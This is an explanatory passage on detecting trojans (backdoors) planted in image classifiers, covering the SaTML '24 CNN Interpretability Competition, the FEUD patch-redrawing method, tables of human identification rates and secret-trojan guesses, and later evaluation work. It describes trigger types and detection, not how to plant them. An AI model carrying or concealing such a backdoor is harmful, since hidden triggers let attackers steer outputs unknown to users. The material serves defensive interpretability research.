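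The group also tried replacing the human judges with a CLIP model. CLIP gave the correct option an average probability of 21% for the Fourier images of the target output, but only 6% for the patches from the frozen generator, although people had done best with those patches. CLIP would therefore have ranked these two methods in the wrong order.

### The 2024 competition

The 49% for all nine methods together became the record to beat in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition*. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries. The winning entry, Yun and colleagues' fine-tuned generator, set a new record on the 12 trojans. Even so, the competition report concludes that it is still difficult to help people diagnose trojans reliably.

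Second place went to Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD), described by Reese and colleagues, which combines pixel-space optimisation with a generator. It first optimises a patch's pixels, with penalties on roughness and on similarity to the target class. A CLIP model then describes the patch in words, and a diffusion model redraws the patch with the help of that description. Unusually, the generator plays no part in finding the patch and only makes it easier to interpret.

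People identified the trigger from FEUD's pictures in 45% of cases on average, compared with 30% for the plain pixel-space patches in the earlier survey. FEUD's average was 59% for patch trojans, 63% for natural features and 13% for styles. The improvement may come from the redrawing, the written description or the extra penalties in the first stage.

The individual cases show how the method goes wrong:

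| Trigger | Description of the patch | People who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | A clownfish in the water | 92% |
| Sandwich | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
| Strawberry | A piece of fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
| Wood grain | Birds sitting on a tree branch | 5% |
| Apple | Someone holding a blue and green object | 3% |

A diffusion model can draw a convincing bird on a branch whether or not the network responds to birds. Redrawing makes the second premise of the argument true, since people can now see a feature, but it adds another way for that feature to differ from the one that affects the network. Anyone relying on the redrawn picture would first have to test it on the attacked network, much as in a copy/paste attack.

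The competition also set a harder task without multiple-choice options. The organisers had planted four secret natural-feature trojans (spoon, carrot, chair and potted plant), and each team could use any method to make one guess per trojan.

| Entry | Secret trojans identified |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned generator (Yun and colleagues) | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs (Nicolson) | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD (Moore and colleagues) | 3 of 4 |
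| Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE (Nguyen) | 1 of 4 |

These are impressive results, because the triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of pictures and the teams had to name an object without a list to choose from. They also suggest that experts who can investigate the network further do better than survey participants who see only ten pictures. However, four trojans are too few to rank the methods, and because the teams could use any means they chose, it is hard to know how much the pictures contributed to each guess. TextCAVs also succeeded without making patches, by relating the network's activations to written concepts.

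### Tests since 2025

More recent work still checks explanations against known facts about a model, but no longer focuses on patches. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces an AI agent that describes in words which visual attributes a model relies on, then evaluates and revises its description. The paper's benchmark covers 18 types of reliance, compared with three types of trigger in the trojan benchmark. The agent consistently did better than versions that could not revise their descriptions, and its results improved with more rounds of revision.

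In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) study methods that describe parts of a vision model in terms of concepts people understand. They argue that simplifying an explanation for readability inevitably makes it less faithful to what the model computes. Patches appear to face a similar trade-off, because every constraint that makes a patch easier to read also excludes some patterns that the network responds to. The frozen generator's results show that this trade-off can be worthwhile when the flaw involves an ordinary object. Judging whether it was worthwhile in a particular case requires testing the explanation on the network without the patch.
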